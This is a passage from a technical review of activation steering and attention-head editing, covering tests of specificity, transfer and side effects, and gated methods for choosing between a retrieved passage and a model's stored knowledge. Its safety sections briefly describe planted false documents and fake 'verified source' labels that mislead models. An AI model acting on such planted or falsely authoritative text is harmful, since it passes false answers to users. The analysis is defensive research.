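The direction for reading the property in model B is therefore Nᵀw, whereas the steering rule maps w to Mw. The two agree if the map is a pure rotation, but in general they differ, so a direction translated correctly for detection may be the wrong one for steering.

Steering vectors translated from one model to another work in several settings. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B versions, and in most cases these followed the same trend as the 8B model's own vectors. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) used a rotation to move vectors from Gemma to Llama, a different model family, and they kept much of the effect of Llama's own vectors. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used transferred vectors to make a model answer in another language, but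 this worked only for some languages, and instructions about format transferred less well.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) goes furthest, testing 437 pairings of a language model and an image classifier trained without text. The researchers fitted one rotation per direction for each pair and excluded the 120 test classes and their close relatives from the fitting. Vectors from the language models improved the average rank of the intended class in the classifiers from 495 to 94. The intended class reached the top five on just over 20% of images, so the control is real but far from reliable. Shuffled vectors had no effect on average.

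These vectors represent things like object classes and output languages. A vector for "follow the passage" might be harder to translate from one model to another, because it acts through attention heads that differ between models.

### Which shared part predicts transfer

A shared backbone is the best predictor of whether a component works in another model without translation. Visual retrieval heads stayed critical in models with new image encoders and different instruction training, so later training seems to matter less than the weights a model started from. Minder and colleagues' direction also worked across versions of Llama. But neither study applied its components unchanged to a model with another backbone, so there is no failed case for comparison. Models with the same backbone also share pretraining data and architecture, and the experiments can't separate their effects.

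A shared backbone is not enough to ensure transfer between modalities. Zeng and colleagues used the same weights for text and images, but recovery still ranged from almost zero for left and right to 0.95 for emotion. The way a model represents images may also matter. UniAR, which has the strongest transfer, builds its image tokens with an encoder trained to match language, while Emu3.5 and Liquid use tokens trained to reproduce pixels. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the three models also differ in other ways.

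Task format is the hardest factor to judge. Park and colleagues found heads by asking for boxes, and the same heads also mattered for questions about attributes, counting and mathematics. However, the team tested transfer between models only with boxes. These experiments only removed heads, so steering would need a separate test. Steering can carry the original format over to a new task, as Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors did when they pushed models back to the format the vectors were extracted from.

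A simple test of whether source control carries over to another model would be to scale L11H14 and the two promotion heads in InternVL3-8B, which has the same backbone as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and therefore heads at the same positions. Repeating the test with recordings and transcripts in an audio model built on that backbone would show whether source control carries over to another modality.

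## Testing whether the steering effect is specific and dependable

Before trying L11H14 in a second model, a researcher should check that its effect in the first is specific and dependable. The effect is specific if the same edit to other heads doesn't produce it, and dependable if it moves most answers the intended way without damaging the model's other abilities. Few source-control studies test either property thoroughly. The best evidence comes from related work on which part of an image a model describes and on steering vectors for traits such as flattery.

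### Gaze heads

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads that follow the part of an image the model is describing. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads, and comic strips with six panels. They asked the model what is happening in each panel in turn and recorded how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to every panel. A head's score is

gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

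where Aₖₖ is the share of the head's attention that falls on panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. A head that spreads 60% of its attention evenly over the six panels scores 0.10, and one that always gives 60% to the right panel scores 0.60. The 100 heads with the highest scores are the gaze heads, and they sit mostly in layers 20 to 28.

To steer the model, Gandikota and Bau added a very large number to these heads' attention scores for one panel and subtracted it from their scores for the other panels. They then asked the model for the main action in the strip without naming a panel. On 500 new strips, with each panel as the target in turn, 83.1% of answers described the target panel, compared with 16.7% by chance. The edit also worked while the model was writing. When they switched the target every 50 tokens, the model kept numbering its descriptions "1,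 2, 3" but described whichever panel the heads were attending to.

Applying the same edit to random heads did not redirect the answers, and applying it to all 1,152 heads produced junk. Gandikota and Bau conclude that the steering effect is specific to the gaze heads. However, Kadir and Sonntag report that the random-head baseline was a single set of 100 heads from layers 20 to 35.

### Twelve ways of choosing heads

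Kadir and Sonntag put this kind of claim to a harder test on the same model. They varied three choices on which earlier studies had differed:

- the question, which identifies a panel either by position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or by content ("Find the truck.")
- the tokens whose attention they measure, which are the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the model's answer
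- the pictures, which are strips of comic panels or strips of photos

This gives 12 sets of 100 heads. The gaze heads correspond to the set that uses comics and questions about position, with attention measured from the last token. Park and colleagues' visual retrieval heads correspond to questions about content, with attention measured from the question or the answer.

Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their 100 gaze heads. Changing the pictures typically left 84 of the 100 on the list, changing the question left 55, and changing the tokens left 49. A model's list of gaze heads therefore depends heavily on how researchers look for them.

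Each set received two scores. For steerability, the model sees four photos in a two-by-two grid and a multiple-choice question in which each option corresponds to one photo. Kadir and Sonntag force the heads to attend to one photo and read off the probability of the correct letter:

steerability = P(correct letter, heads on the correct photo) − P(correct letter, heads on a wrong photo)

If the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.45, the score is 0.15. Both runs use the same pictures and prompt, so any bias toward a particular letter cancels out.

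For necessity, the model sees one photo and has to say what it shows, while the researchers block the heads' attention to the image:

necessity = drop in P(correct letter) with the right photo − drop with an unrelated photo

The second term is meant to remove the effect of any general damage from the edit. In practice it did little, because the model was already close to guessing when given an unrelated photo, so the edit could hardly make its performance worse. Kadir and Sonntag noticed this and added another check. They blocked the image for sets of heads chosen to be disruptive, such as three whole layers or 400 random heads, and these sets scored at most 0.025.

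### Random heads from the same layers

For each chosen head, the researchers drew a random head from the unchosen ones in the same layer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used the same kind of matching when it removed heads from a reasoning model, because chosen heads tend to cluster in certain layers and an unmatched comparison might only show that those layers matter.

The table shows the six sets found on strips of photos. The random column is the average of 20 matched sets.

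| Question | Attention measured from | Steerability | Steerability, random sets | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token | 0.159 | 0.092 | −0.002 |
| Position | Answer | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| Position | Question | 0.169 | −0.056 | 0.036 |
| Content | Last token | −0.132 | 0.257 | −0.002 |
| Content | Answer | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Content | Question | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.126 |

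None of the 12 chosen sets steered significantly better than its random sets. The most necessary set, shown in the bottom row, steered about as well as the average random set. The set built with the gaze-head recipe on comics scored −0.003 for steerability and −0.009 for necessity.

On necessity, by contrast, random sets scored almost exactly zero. Two chosen sets stood out, both from questions about content with attention measured from the question. Kadir and Sonntag compared each with 250 random sets, and the chosen sets scored 17 and 19 standard deviations above the random averages.

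Those figures make the effect sound bigger than it is, because random sets of heads vary so little (their standard deviation is 0.007) that even a modest effect is many standard deviations away. When these heads couldn't access the image, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.995 to about 0.88. The model relies on them more than on any random set, but it can usually answer correctly without them.

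The heads that attend most to images were also unnecessary. Blocking the image for the 100 most image-focused heads gave a score of −0.002. Attention is therefore a poor guide to what a model needs, though it is easy to measure.

The position of the edit mattered too. Blocking the necessary heads only at the last token did no damage, while blocking them at the question and answer options did as much damage as blocking them everywhere. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that much of the choice between picture and text happens before the last token.

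### Why one random set misleads

Steerability scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a chosen set that scores 0.15 can look like a real discovery or look useless, depending on which random set it is compared with.

A ranking against many random sets avoids this problem. If b of R random sets score at least as high as the chosen one,

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

A chosen set that is no better than random has a 1 in 2 chance of beating a single random set, a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20, and a 1 in 251 chance of beating all 250. Kadir and Sonntag needed the larger number because they were testing 12 sets at once, and any of the 12 could have won by luck. Multiplying 1/251 by 12 gives 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

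The researchers could not explain why results vary so much between random sets of heads. Neither the heads' layers nor their usual attention to images accounted for it. The strength of the edit may be part of the reason. It adds 10,000 to the attention scores for one photo, which after the softmax leaves almost no attention for anything else, including the text. The hundred edited heads lose whatever they normally take from the question, and the result may depend on which heads are chosen.

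Steering along a random direction in the residual stream can also change a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of the target category in a model's output by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest steering strengths. The chosen direction moved the rate by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, but an effect of about 7 points would have been hard to tell from noise.

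Shuffling the labels before computing a direction gives a stricter control than using a random direction, because the shuffled direction comes from the same activations. But it can be too strict, because a control that still points partly in the true direction will also steer the model. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines how much of the true direction such a control retains. This may be relevant to Shih and colleagues' experiment with several coordinates, where directions from shuffled labels worked as well as the real ones.

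### How far the negative result reaches

Kadir and Sonntag's result comes from a very strong edit, which added 10,000 to the attention scores. In a small pilot, they added only 3. The two most necessary sets then reached steerability scores of 0.87 and 0.79, each far above all five of its random sets. The gaze heads found on comics also beat all five of theirs (0.31 against an average of −0.13). With only five random sets, p cannot fall below 1/6, so the pilot isn't conclusive. Still, it suggests that some heads have a specific steering effect, and that strong edits hide this by overwhelming the model.

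The tasks also differ. Kadir and Sonntag score one letter in a grid of photos, while Gandikota and Bau score written answers about comic strips. Nobody has shown that random heads from the same layers can redirect 83% of answers about comics.

Some of Kadir and Sonntag's other data favour the gaze heads. On a suite of 14 pointing tasks, they compared the top 20 gaze heads with one matched random set in each of eight further models. The gaze heads scored higher in all eight, although the margin in one was negligible. If gaze heads were no better than random heads, this result would occur about once in 256 tries. In the original model, however, a random set achieved 73% of the gaze heads' effect on the 11 tasks without known flaws. The evidence suggests that published comparisons with one random set did not establish that the effect is specific to the gaze heads, and that the question is still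 open.

Neither study tests the edit that Hua and colleagues used, which scales the output of a single head without changing its attention. The equivalent control for L11H14 would be to multiply the output of each of the other 27 heads in layer 11 by 10, one at a time, on the same five datasets. If several of them raised accuracy on CIFAR images as much as L11H14 does, the effect would not be specific to L11H14.

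How researchers select heads probably matters too. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* selects heads by how much they contribute to the answer's logits rather than by where they attend. In its tests, steering a random half of the heads worked much worse than steering the selected ones and made the output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering the heads the method had rejected was worse still. This is better evidence of specificity than either study of visual heads provides, though it concerns conflicts between instructions, not between sources of fact.

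*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of removing each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The correct way is to delete a head's output before the layer's output matrix mixes the heads together. The naive way is to delete a slice of the mixed result, which is wrong because no slice belongs to a single head. The two methods' effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), so this mistake can produce a very different list of important heads.

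### Inputs that move the wrong way

A specific effect can still be unreliable. By their own account, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much steering varies from one input to the next. They used 40 datasets, mostly about a model's traits and opinions, in which each question offers two answers labelled A and B. They built a vector for each dataset from the difference between average activations and added it at the last token with strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a line:

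lead of the intended answer = constant + s × λ

The slope s measures steerability. It is negative when the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

An average slope can hide large differences between inputs. The average is 0.5 if every input has a slope of 0.5, but also if half have a slope of 2 and half have a slope of −1. Tan and colleagues found wide variation in every dataset, including negative slopes. In several datasets, the vector moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way.

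Part of the cause was a trivial effect of the answer labels. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the training data. Balancing therefore doesn't guarantee a vector that is unaffected by the labels. Source-control tests with multiple-choice answers could have the same problem, and an average over all labels would hide it.

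They also tested each vector under four changes of prompt:

- from a plain prompt to one where the user encourages the trait
- from a plain prompt to one where the user discourages it
- from a system message that encourages the trait to a user message that discourages it
- from a system message that discourages the trait to a user message that encourages it

Vectors that worked well on their original prompts generally worked on the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama 2 and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5. But they were weaker on average, and for some traits they failed. They tended to carry over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for source control, which aims to make a model rely on a source it would otherwise ignore.

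Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, with correlations of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, but this is too strong for the changed prompts, where one model's ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other's. The comparison also covers only two models, both now old.

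### What later studies changed

On average, steering has worked about as well on new examples of the same kind. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built vectors for seven traits, such as flattery and refusal, in four models. Raj chose the layer and strength using one set of questions, then tested the same settings on another. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second. Random directions, directions from shuffled labels, and random directions that disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the vectors did all had effects close to zero. The evidence for specificity is therefore stronger for vectors than for visual heads.

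The effect shrank when the topic changed. Vectors for flattery built on questions about language technology were tested on politics, and vice versa. They typically kept a little under half of their effect, counting only cases where the vector had clearly worked in the first place.

Written answers were a bigger problem. A language model scored them from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the trait:

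| Trait | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Flattery was the only trait that steering changed as intended in both directions. Steering the models away from hallucination made them hallucinate slightly more. These scores come from only 24 prompts per trait and nobody checked them against human ratings, but they show that relying on multiple-choice tests is risky. Most source-control studies score a single word or a short answer, so they could miss the same failure.

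Other researchers have tried to predict failures, with mixed success. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that a vector works better when the two groups of activations it is computed from are well separated. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no such relationship across 50 behaviours, where separation explained 0.2% of the variation in success. The two papers may be measuring different things, because the 2025 study uses the size of the difference between the groups, which can be large even when the groups overlap.

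*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) grouped the prompts on which steering failed by their activations. In the largest group, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper attributes this to the model not representing the concept for that prompt. If the same holds for source control, an edit towards stored knowledge would fail whenever the model doesn't know the answer, however well the researcher tunes the edit.

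Steering can also fail because, as *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes, a fixed strength can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. The paper tries to predict from the model's activations whether an edit will succeed, before the model finishes its answer. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) instead tries to repair the vector by removing the part to which the model's behaviour is most sensitive. It says that vectors push 30% to 50% of inputs the wrong way, citing Tan and colleagues, but they found proportions near half only in some datasets.

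How the steering vector is built matters, just as how the heads are chosen does. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors built from activations on the prompt, the answer, or both, taken either at the last token or as an average over all tokens. *SteerCheck* cites this work as evidence that changing only where the activations come from can change whether steering succeeds.

### Losses in general ability

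Steering that works as intended may still make the model worse at other things. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) is one of the few papers on source control to check this, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. When its method edited only the last token of the prompt, the model did about as well as with the baseline method on MMLU and better on GSM8K. An edit that is safe at one token can do severe harm when applied to all of them. When every token was edited, performance collapsed under the baseline's best settings and the model wrote fragments of web addresses, while the paper's own method did little harm.

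Reported losses from other kinds of steering range from negligible to severe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that scores on MMLU and a set of trivia questions typically changed by less than 5%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method kept Llama-3.3-70B within about 3 points of its unsteered MMLU score, while another lowered the score by 16 points. The second method was supposed to correct only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary, but many ordinary tokens also fell on that side. A method that steers only under certain conditions can therefore damage performance if harmless text meets those conditions.

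Raj's study explains some of this disagreement. Raj chose strengths that kept losses on MMLU and two similar tests within a fixed limit, then checked both the steering effect and the losses on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, 9 of 24 edits passed both checks, and with a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. Raising the limit to 5 points helped little (43 of 56).

The pass rate at 1 point is low partly because the tests are small. Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to stay above the limit. If an edit changes 5% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse, average accuracy stays the same. But the interval still extends about 1.1 points below zero, so the edit fails.

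More worryingly, edits chosen to protect MMLU still reduced accuracy on GSM8K, by 10 points on average with the 3-point limit. Each test had only 64 problems, and just 14 of the 56 individual drops were clearly different from zero, so the average is more reliable than any single drop. A likely reason for the drop is that a maths problem needs many correct steps in a row, any of which a small disturbance can spoil, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one letter.

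*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) studied how steering one behaviour affects others, across 67 behaviours in three models. Side effects were common and often lopsided, so that steering towards A could increase B while steering towards B reduced A. Similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of these effects. A researcher therefore can't rule out a side effect on refusal, for example, by showing that the source direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

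The broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), tests 23 methods of making a model's answers express a given concept, using two Gemma 2 models. No activation-steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects.

The table shows three of the methods in the smaller model. A language model gave each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it addressed the user's request. "Average difference" is the type of vector that many source-control studies use. A-PSR learns a direction and adjusts its strength at each token.

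| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain in concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The average-difference vector steers just as strongly in other languages as in English, but it harms relevance more than twice as much. If a transfer test measured only the intended effect, the vector would appear to transfer completely.

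Prompting may compete less well with steering when the goal is to control which source a model trusts. Pan and colleagues' attention edit outperformed an instruction on all their datasets, but Minder and colleagues' steering direction did worse than the instruction it replaced. Neither comparison measured side effects as broadly as Yang and colleagues do.

### Controls for a claim of source control

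- Compare the chosen heads with at least 20 random sets from the same layers, and report their rank. Single random sets in Kadir and Sonntag's test scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84.
- Repeat the comparison at several strengths. In the pilot, gaze heads from comics beat their random sets at a strength of 3, while at 10,000 they did not stand out.
- Test necessity separately from steerability. The most necessary set of heads steered no better than random ones.
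- Search again with another question and other token positions. Each of these changes replaced about half of the heads.
- Fix the heads, layer and strength before testing on new topics and prompts. Raj's flattery vectors lost more than half of their effect when the topic changed.
- Report how many inputs move the wrong way, separately for each answer label. Tan and colleagues found datasets where almost half did.
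- Score full written answers. Raj's edit against hallucination slightly increased it there.
- Measure abilities that played no part in choosing the strength, including multi-step reasoning. Edits that passed on MMLU still cost 10 points on GSM8K.
- Compare both the effect and the side effects with those of a plain instruction. No steering method in Yang and colleagues' comparison beat a good prompt on both.

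## Using source control for safety

A steering edit could pass all of those controls and still be unsafe to rely on. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers staff questions from retrieved documents, and an edit reliably makes it follow the documents over its stored knowledge. The edit helps when the documents contain newer guidance than the model learned in training, but it does harm when a document is outdated, mistaken or planted to make the assistant give a false answer.

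### What a safety use requires

The edits described so far make the model rely more on a source that a researcher has already chosen. A deployed system needs a rule for choosing a source for each question, and that rule needs a better basis than which source the model relies on by default.

The edit also has to work on untested wording. Steering directions can lose most of their effect when the task changes. However, *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* reports consistent gains after tuning its edits on two datasets with simple answer swaps and applying the same settings to FaithEval, a dataset of more complex passages written around false answers. But nobody wrote those passages to defeat the edit. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works, so the failure rate on the worst inputs matters more than the average failure rate.

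How well steering works can also depend on the task and on which source the edit favours. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found this when steering code-writing models whose prompts contradicted what they had learned in training. The paper suggests that models are easier to steer towards knowledge they saw often in training, and towards the prompt where their own knowledge is weak.

The effect must also last through long answers and tool use, where the model calls other software and reads the results. Each result adds text from a new source, so a choice made at the last token of the original prompt may no longer fit. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tests whether stored activation shifts can influence a later session. The shifts carried broad leanings, but only within a narrow range of strengths, and they couldn't carry facts. A stored dislike came back as a like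 unless the researchers subtracted the opposite experience. These results suggest that steering might preserve a general lean towards an operator's documents, but that a warning about one unreliable document would have to stay in the prompt.

Finally, the model has to keep its other abilities, and edits that look harmless on a multiple-choice exam can still damage multi-step reasoning.

### Why a fixed setting is not enough

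Take questions on which the passage and the model's stored knowledge disagree and exactly one of them is right. The passage is right in a share r of cases, and a fixed edit makes the model follow the passage with probability f. If f is the same whether the passage is right or wrong, then

accuracy = r × f + (1 − r) × (1 − f)

With r = 0.8, always following the passage gives 80%, following it half the time gives 50%, and never following it gives 20%. The best that a fixed setting can do is match the more reliable source. To do better, the model has to follow right passages more often than wrong ones:

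accuracy = r × f_right + (1 − r) × (1 − f_wrong)

If the model follows 95% of the right passages and 40% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 0.76 + 0.12 = 88%.

The formula also shows why average accuracy is a poor measure of safety. If one document in a thousand is false, a model that always follows documents scores 99.9%, but it gives the attacker's answer every time an attacker plants a false document.

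*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) finds that existing methods for handling conflicts between context and memory do well only when they favour the correct source. Methods that follow the context perform very badly when the context is wrong, and a method that favours the model's memory gains nothing when the context is right. A model left to choose for itself follows a wrong context almost as often as the context-following methods do. The paper's own method uses a single number, π, to set in advance how far to trust the context. Its total score hardly changed for values of π between 0.1 and 0.5, but at 0.99 it behaved like ordinary context-following. A high value is still right when the model knows nothing about the question.

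Unlike steering towards one source, that method can also alert the user when the sources disagree. It did so in 39% of such cases with a Qwen model and 31% with a Llama model.

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* adds one vector to move answers towards either stored knowledge or the passage, depending on the sign and size of the multiplier. The vector doesn't indicate which sign a given question needs, so someone still has to choose it.

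### ContextFocus: one vector for every input

Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, show what a well-made fixed edit can do. For 1,501 questions from NQ-Swap, they compare a prompt that contains an instruction to use the passage, the passage and the question with a prompt that contains only the question:

v = average(instruction + passage + question) − average(question only)

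They add 2v at one middle layer for every token the model generates. They chose the layer using another 200 NQ-Swap questions, then tested the edit on ConFiQA, a set of questions with false passages. The table shows the percentage of responses that gave the passage's false answer. "Prompt" means attributing the passage to someone called Bob and asking for the answer in Bob's opinion.

| Model and questions | Unedited | Prompt | ContextFocus | Both |
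|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, single-step | 35 | 70 | 71 | 78 |
| Llama 8B, multi-step, one false fact | 30 | 37 | 54 | 49 |
| Llama 8B, multi-step, several false facts | 12 | 30 | 53 | 49 |
| Llama 70B, single-step | 47 | 64 | 66 | 75 |
| Llama 70B, multi-step, one false fact | 37 | 52 | 47 | 54 |
| Llama 70B, multi-step, several false facts | 29 | 51 | 41 | 53 |

The edit works in a model with 70 billion parameters, which is much larger than most in this field. But its gains there are about a third to a half of those in the 8B model, and on multi-step questions the prompt alone does better than steering alone. Anand and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 for both models, so tuning it for the larger model might improve the results.

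A high score on ConFiQA can be a bad sign for safety. One passage credits John Williams with the music for the 1997 film *Titanic*. The unedited 8B model replies that the composer was James Horner, contrary to the passage, while the steered model repeats that it was Williams. ConFiQA counts the Horner answer as a failure, although it is true and alerts the user to an error. Steering also cut the average length of the 8B model's answers from 31 tokens to 16, perhaps partly because the model stopped adding such corrections.

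Anand and colleagues want models to accept news that postdates their training, such as the appointment of a company's new chief executive. Their edit does this, but it applies the same vector at the same strength to new facts and false ones. They suggest that future work adjust the strength to the input.

The multiplier has a narrow usable range. In the 8B model, raising it from 2 to 3 lowered the share of answers that followed the passage from 71% to 57%. At 4, the share was 24%, and more than half of the outputs contained obvious repetition.

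### SPARK: a gate that learns when to use memory

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, train a small gate to make the choice for each input. They first released the method under the name SHIFT. It rests on the idea that MLP blocks supply much of a model's stored knowledge, so scaling their output should change how much that knowledge contributes:

new activation = old activation + α × MLP output

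α = 2σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the current activation, and each layer has its own weights w and constant b. The function σ gives a value between 0 and 1, so α lies between 0 and 2. Training starts with w and b at zero, so α is 1 and the model is unchanged. If w·x + b rises to 1, α becomes 1.46 and the MLP block contributes more. If it falls to −1, α becomes 0.54 and the block contributes less. Training changes only w and b, about 131,000 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B.

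The training data come from question-answering datasets. For each question, the researchers do the following:

1. Ask the model five times without a passage, and keep the question if at least three answers agree.
2. If that answer is right, add a retrieved passage that doesn't contain it. The gate should learn to keep the stored answer.
3. If that answer is wrong, add a passage that supports the right one. The gate should learn to follow the passage.

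For Qwen3-8B, this gave 14,265 training examples, split almost equally between the two kinds. The model generates four answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning adjusts the gate to favour answers that match the target and follow the required format.

Average scores make the method look barely useful for the larger model. On six datasets, mostly with ordinary passages, Qwen3-8B rose from 75.1 to 75.9 in F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer where 100 is perfect. Separating the cases gives a different picture. These are averages over the same six datasets:

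| Stored answer | Passage | Unedited | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 66.1 | 66.1 |

SPARK raises the score by 11.5 points where the passage is wrong and doesn't lower it where only the passage is right. According to the formula above, a fixed setting can't do both, and the paper's comparison supports that. When the researchers trained a gate that ignores the input and always applies the same α, Qwen3-8B scored 78.3 on three of the datasets, the same as with no gate. With SPARK, it scored 79.2.

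The resulting control is still weak. The model usually answers the questions in the middle row correctly on its own, so a score of 52 means that a bad passage still hurts its performance a great deal. The gate values also separate the two kinds of conflict only moderately. A classifier using them ranks a random pair of cases correctly 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The "wrong" passages are a bigger limitation. The selection rule requires only that a passage is similar to the question and lacks the stored answer, so the passage need not contain a false claim. For a question about which club Joe Ford played for, the passage describes a different footballer, Peter Ford. For a question about who won Mexico's presidential election in 2000, the passage mentions Vicente Fox's reform pledges and the transfer of power that year, which supports the right answer, Fox. SPARK therefore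 learns mainly to ignore unhelpful passages. A fluent document that asserts a false answer is a harder test and more relevant to safety.

Li, Huang and colleagues also tested the gate on ConFiQA, where Qwen3-8B's score rose by 1 to 9 points on the three kinds of question. That benchmark rewards answers that follow a false passage, whereas half of the gate's training rewards keeping a correct stored answer. The gain may show that the gate works on new prompts, but it doesn't show that the gate picks the reliable source.

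In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, much of the improvement comes from the form of the answers. On three datasets, full training raised the score from 59.9 to 69.1, but training on the format alone raised it to 65.2. The loss of general ability is small. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by 1.2 points in this model and changed by less than 0.3 points in the other five, which have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

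### COMPASS: adjusting attention while the model writes

A gate can also respond to signs of trouble during an answer. Sahay, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, try to reduce hallucinations, by which they mean statements that the supplied passage doesn't support. At each token, the system does the following:

1. For every attention head, it measures the share p of attention that goes to the passage and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)).
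2. It calculates the mean, the spread and the change in this score over the last 4, 8 and 16 tokens. For Llama-2-7B, that gives 9,216 numbers. A classifier turns them into a risk of hallucination.
3. A controller compares a smoothed version of the risk with a threshold and sets a strength ρ between 0 and 1.
4. At the next token, the system adds a small bonus to the attention scores for the passage, in 16 heads per layer in the upper half of the model.

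The controller works like a thermostat that reacts to both the size and the duration of an error. With the paper's settings, and ignoring a limit on how fast the strength can change,

ρ = 0.8 × (risk − threshold) + 0.2 × running total of (risk − threshold)

If the risk stays at 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, ρ is 0.20 at the first token and 0.24 at the second. The edit gets stronger if the problem persists and stops when the risk falls.

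To train the classifier, the researchers had four models write answers and summaries on four datasets, then had another language model mark the unsupported statements. Its labels agreed with human judgment on 93% of a sample of 100. The classifier ranked risky tokens above safe ones 79% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

COMPASS lowered hallucination rates by a modest 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points in models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Its edit is small because the 16 heads in a layer share the strength ρ. Even at the maximum, an average head with half of its attention on the passage rises only to about 52%. By contrast, Pan and colleagues' edit to vision-language models almost completely cut off one source. The COMPASS paper lists random heads as a baseline but gives no figures for them, so it is unclear how much the choice of heads contributes.

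COMPASS controls when to steer, but it can only steer the model towards the passage because its strength can't be negative. If a passage is false and the model begins to give the true answer from memory, the classifier would probably report a high risk because the passage doesn't support that answer. The controller would then push the model towards the false claim. Sahay and colleagues acknowledge that hostile settings remain untested and that token-by-token decisions can miss a long answer's slow drift away from its sources.

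### What a gate would need to know

Detecting that two sources disagree is easier than working out which one is right. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues found that a linear boundary can separate activations in which the passage and stored knowledge agree from those in which they conflict. A gate could use this boundary to stay inactive when the two agree. But a conflict can arise because either the passage or the model's knowledge is outdated, and these cases call for opposite edits.

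The model's confidence is one clue to which source it should trust. *Towards Context-Robust LLMs* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed an earlier gated method for balancing internal knowledge against misleading or unhelpful passages. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose between sources without steering, based on how well a passage matches the question, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model can answer alone. Such signals help when the model knows the answer, but much less when it is confident and wrong or when a false passage is relevant and internally consistent.

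Two documents can also conflict, and the model may prefer one for a poor reason. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) studies 5,781 synthetic examples and finds that models often detect such conflicts internally but put too much trust in whichever evidence comes first. Its steering method reduces this bias without labels. A fixed edit works well here because the order of documents is usually unrelated to their reliability, so the edit can reduce the bias without identifying which document is right. The model still has to make that judgment.

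Some of the best evidence about a document's reliability comes from outside the model's activations. The software that retrieves the document may have data on who wrote it, when it last changed and whether other records agree with it. A steering method could use this data to set which source the model trusts. That would be safer than letting the model infer reliability from the document's tone.

### Claims of authority

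Models respond strongly to tone and labels, which are easy to fake because anyone who can add text to a document can also call it verified. *Authority Bias in Language Models* added notes to trivia questions saying that a verified source supported a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, such a note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers the model had gotten right without it. Models complied more often when the source sounded more authoritative.

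Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found a similar pattern in 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical reasoning. They attributed wrong answers to people at four levels of expertise. The models were misled more, and were more confident in the wrong answers, when the person had greater expertise.

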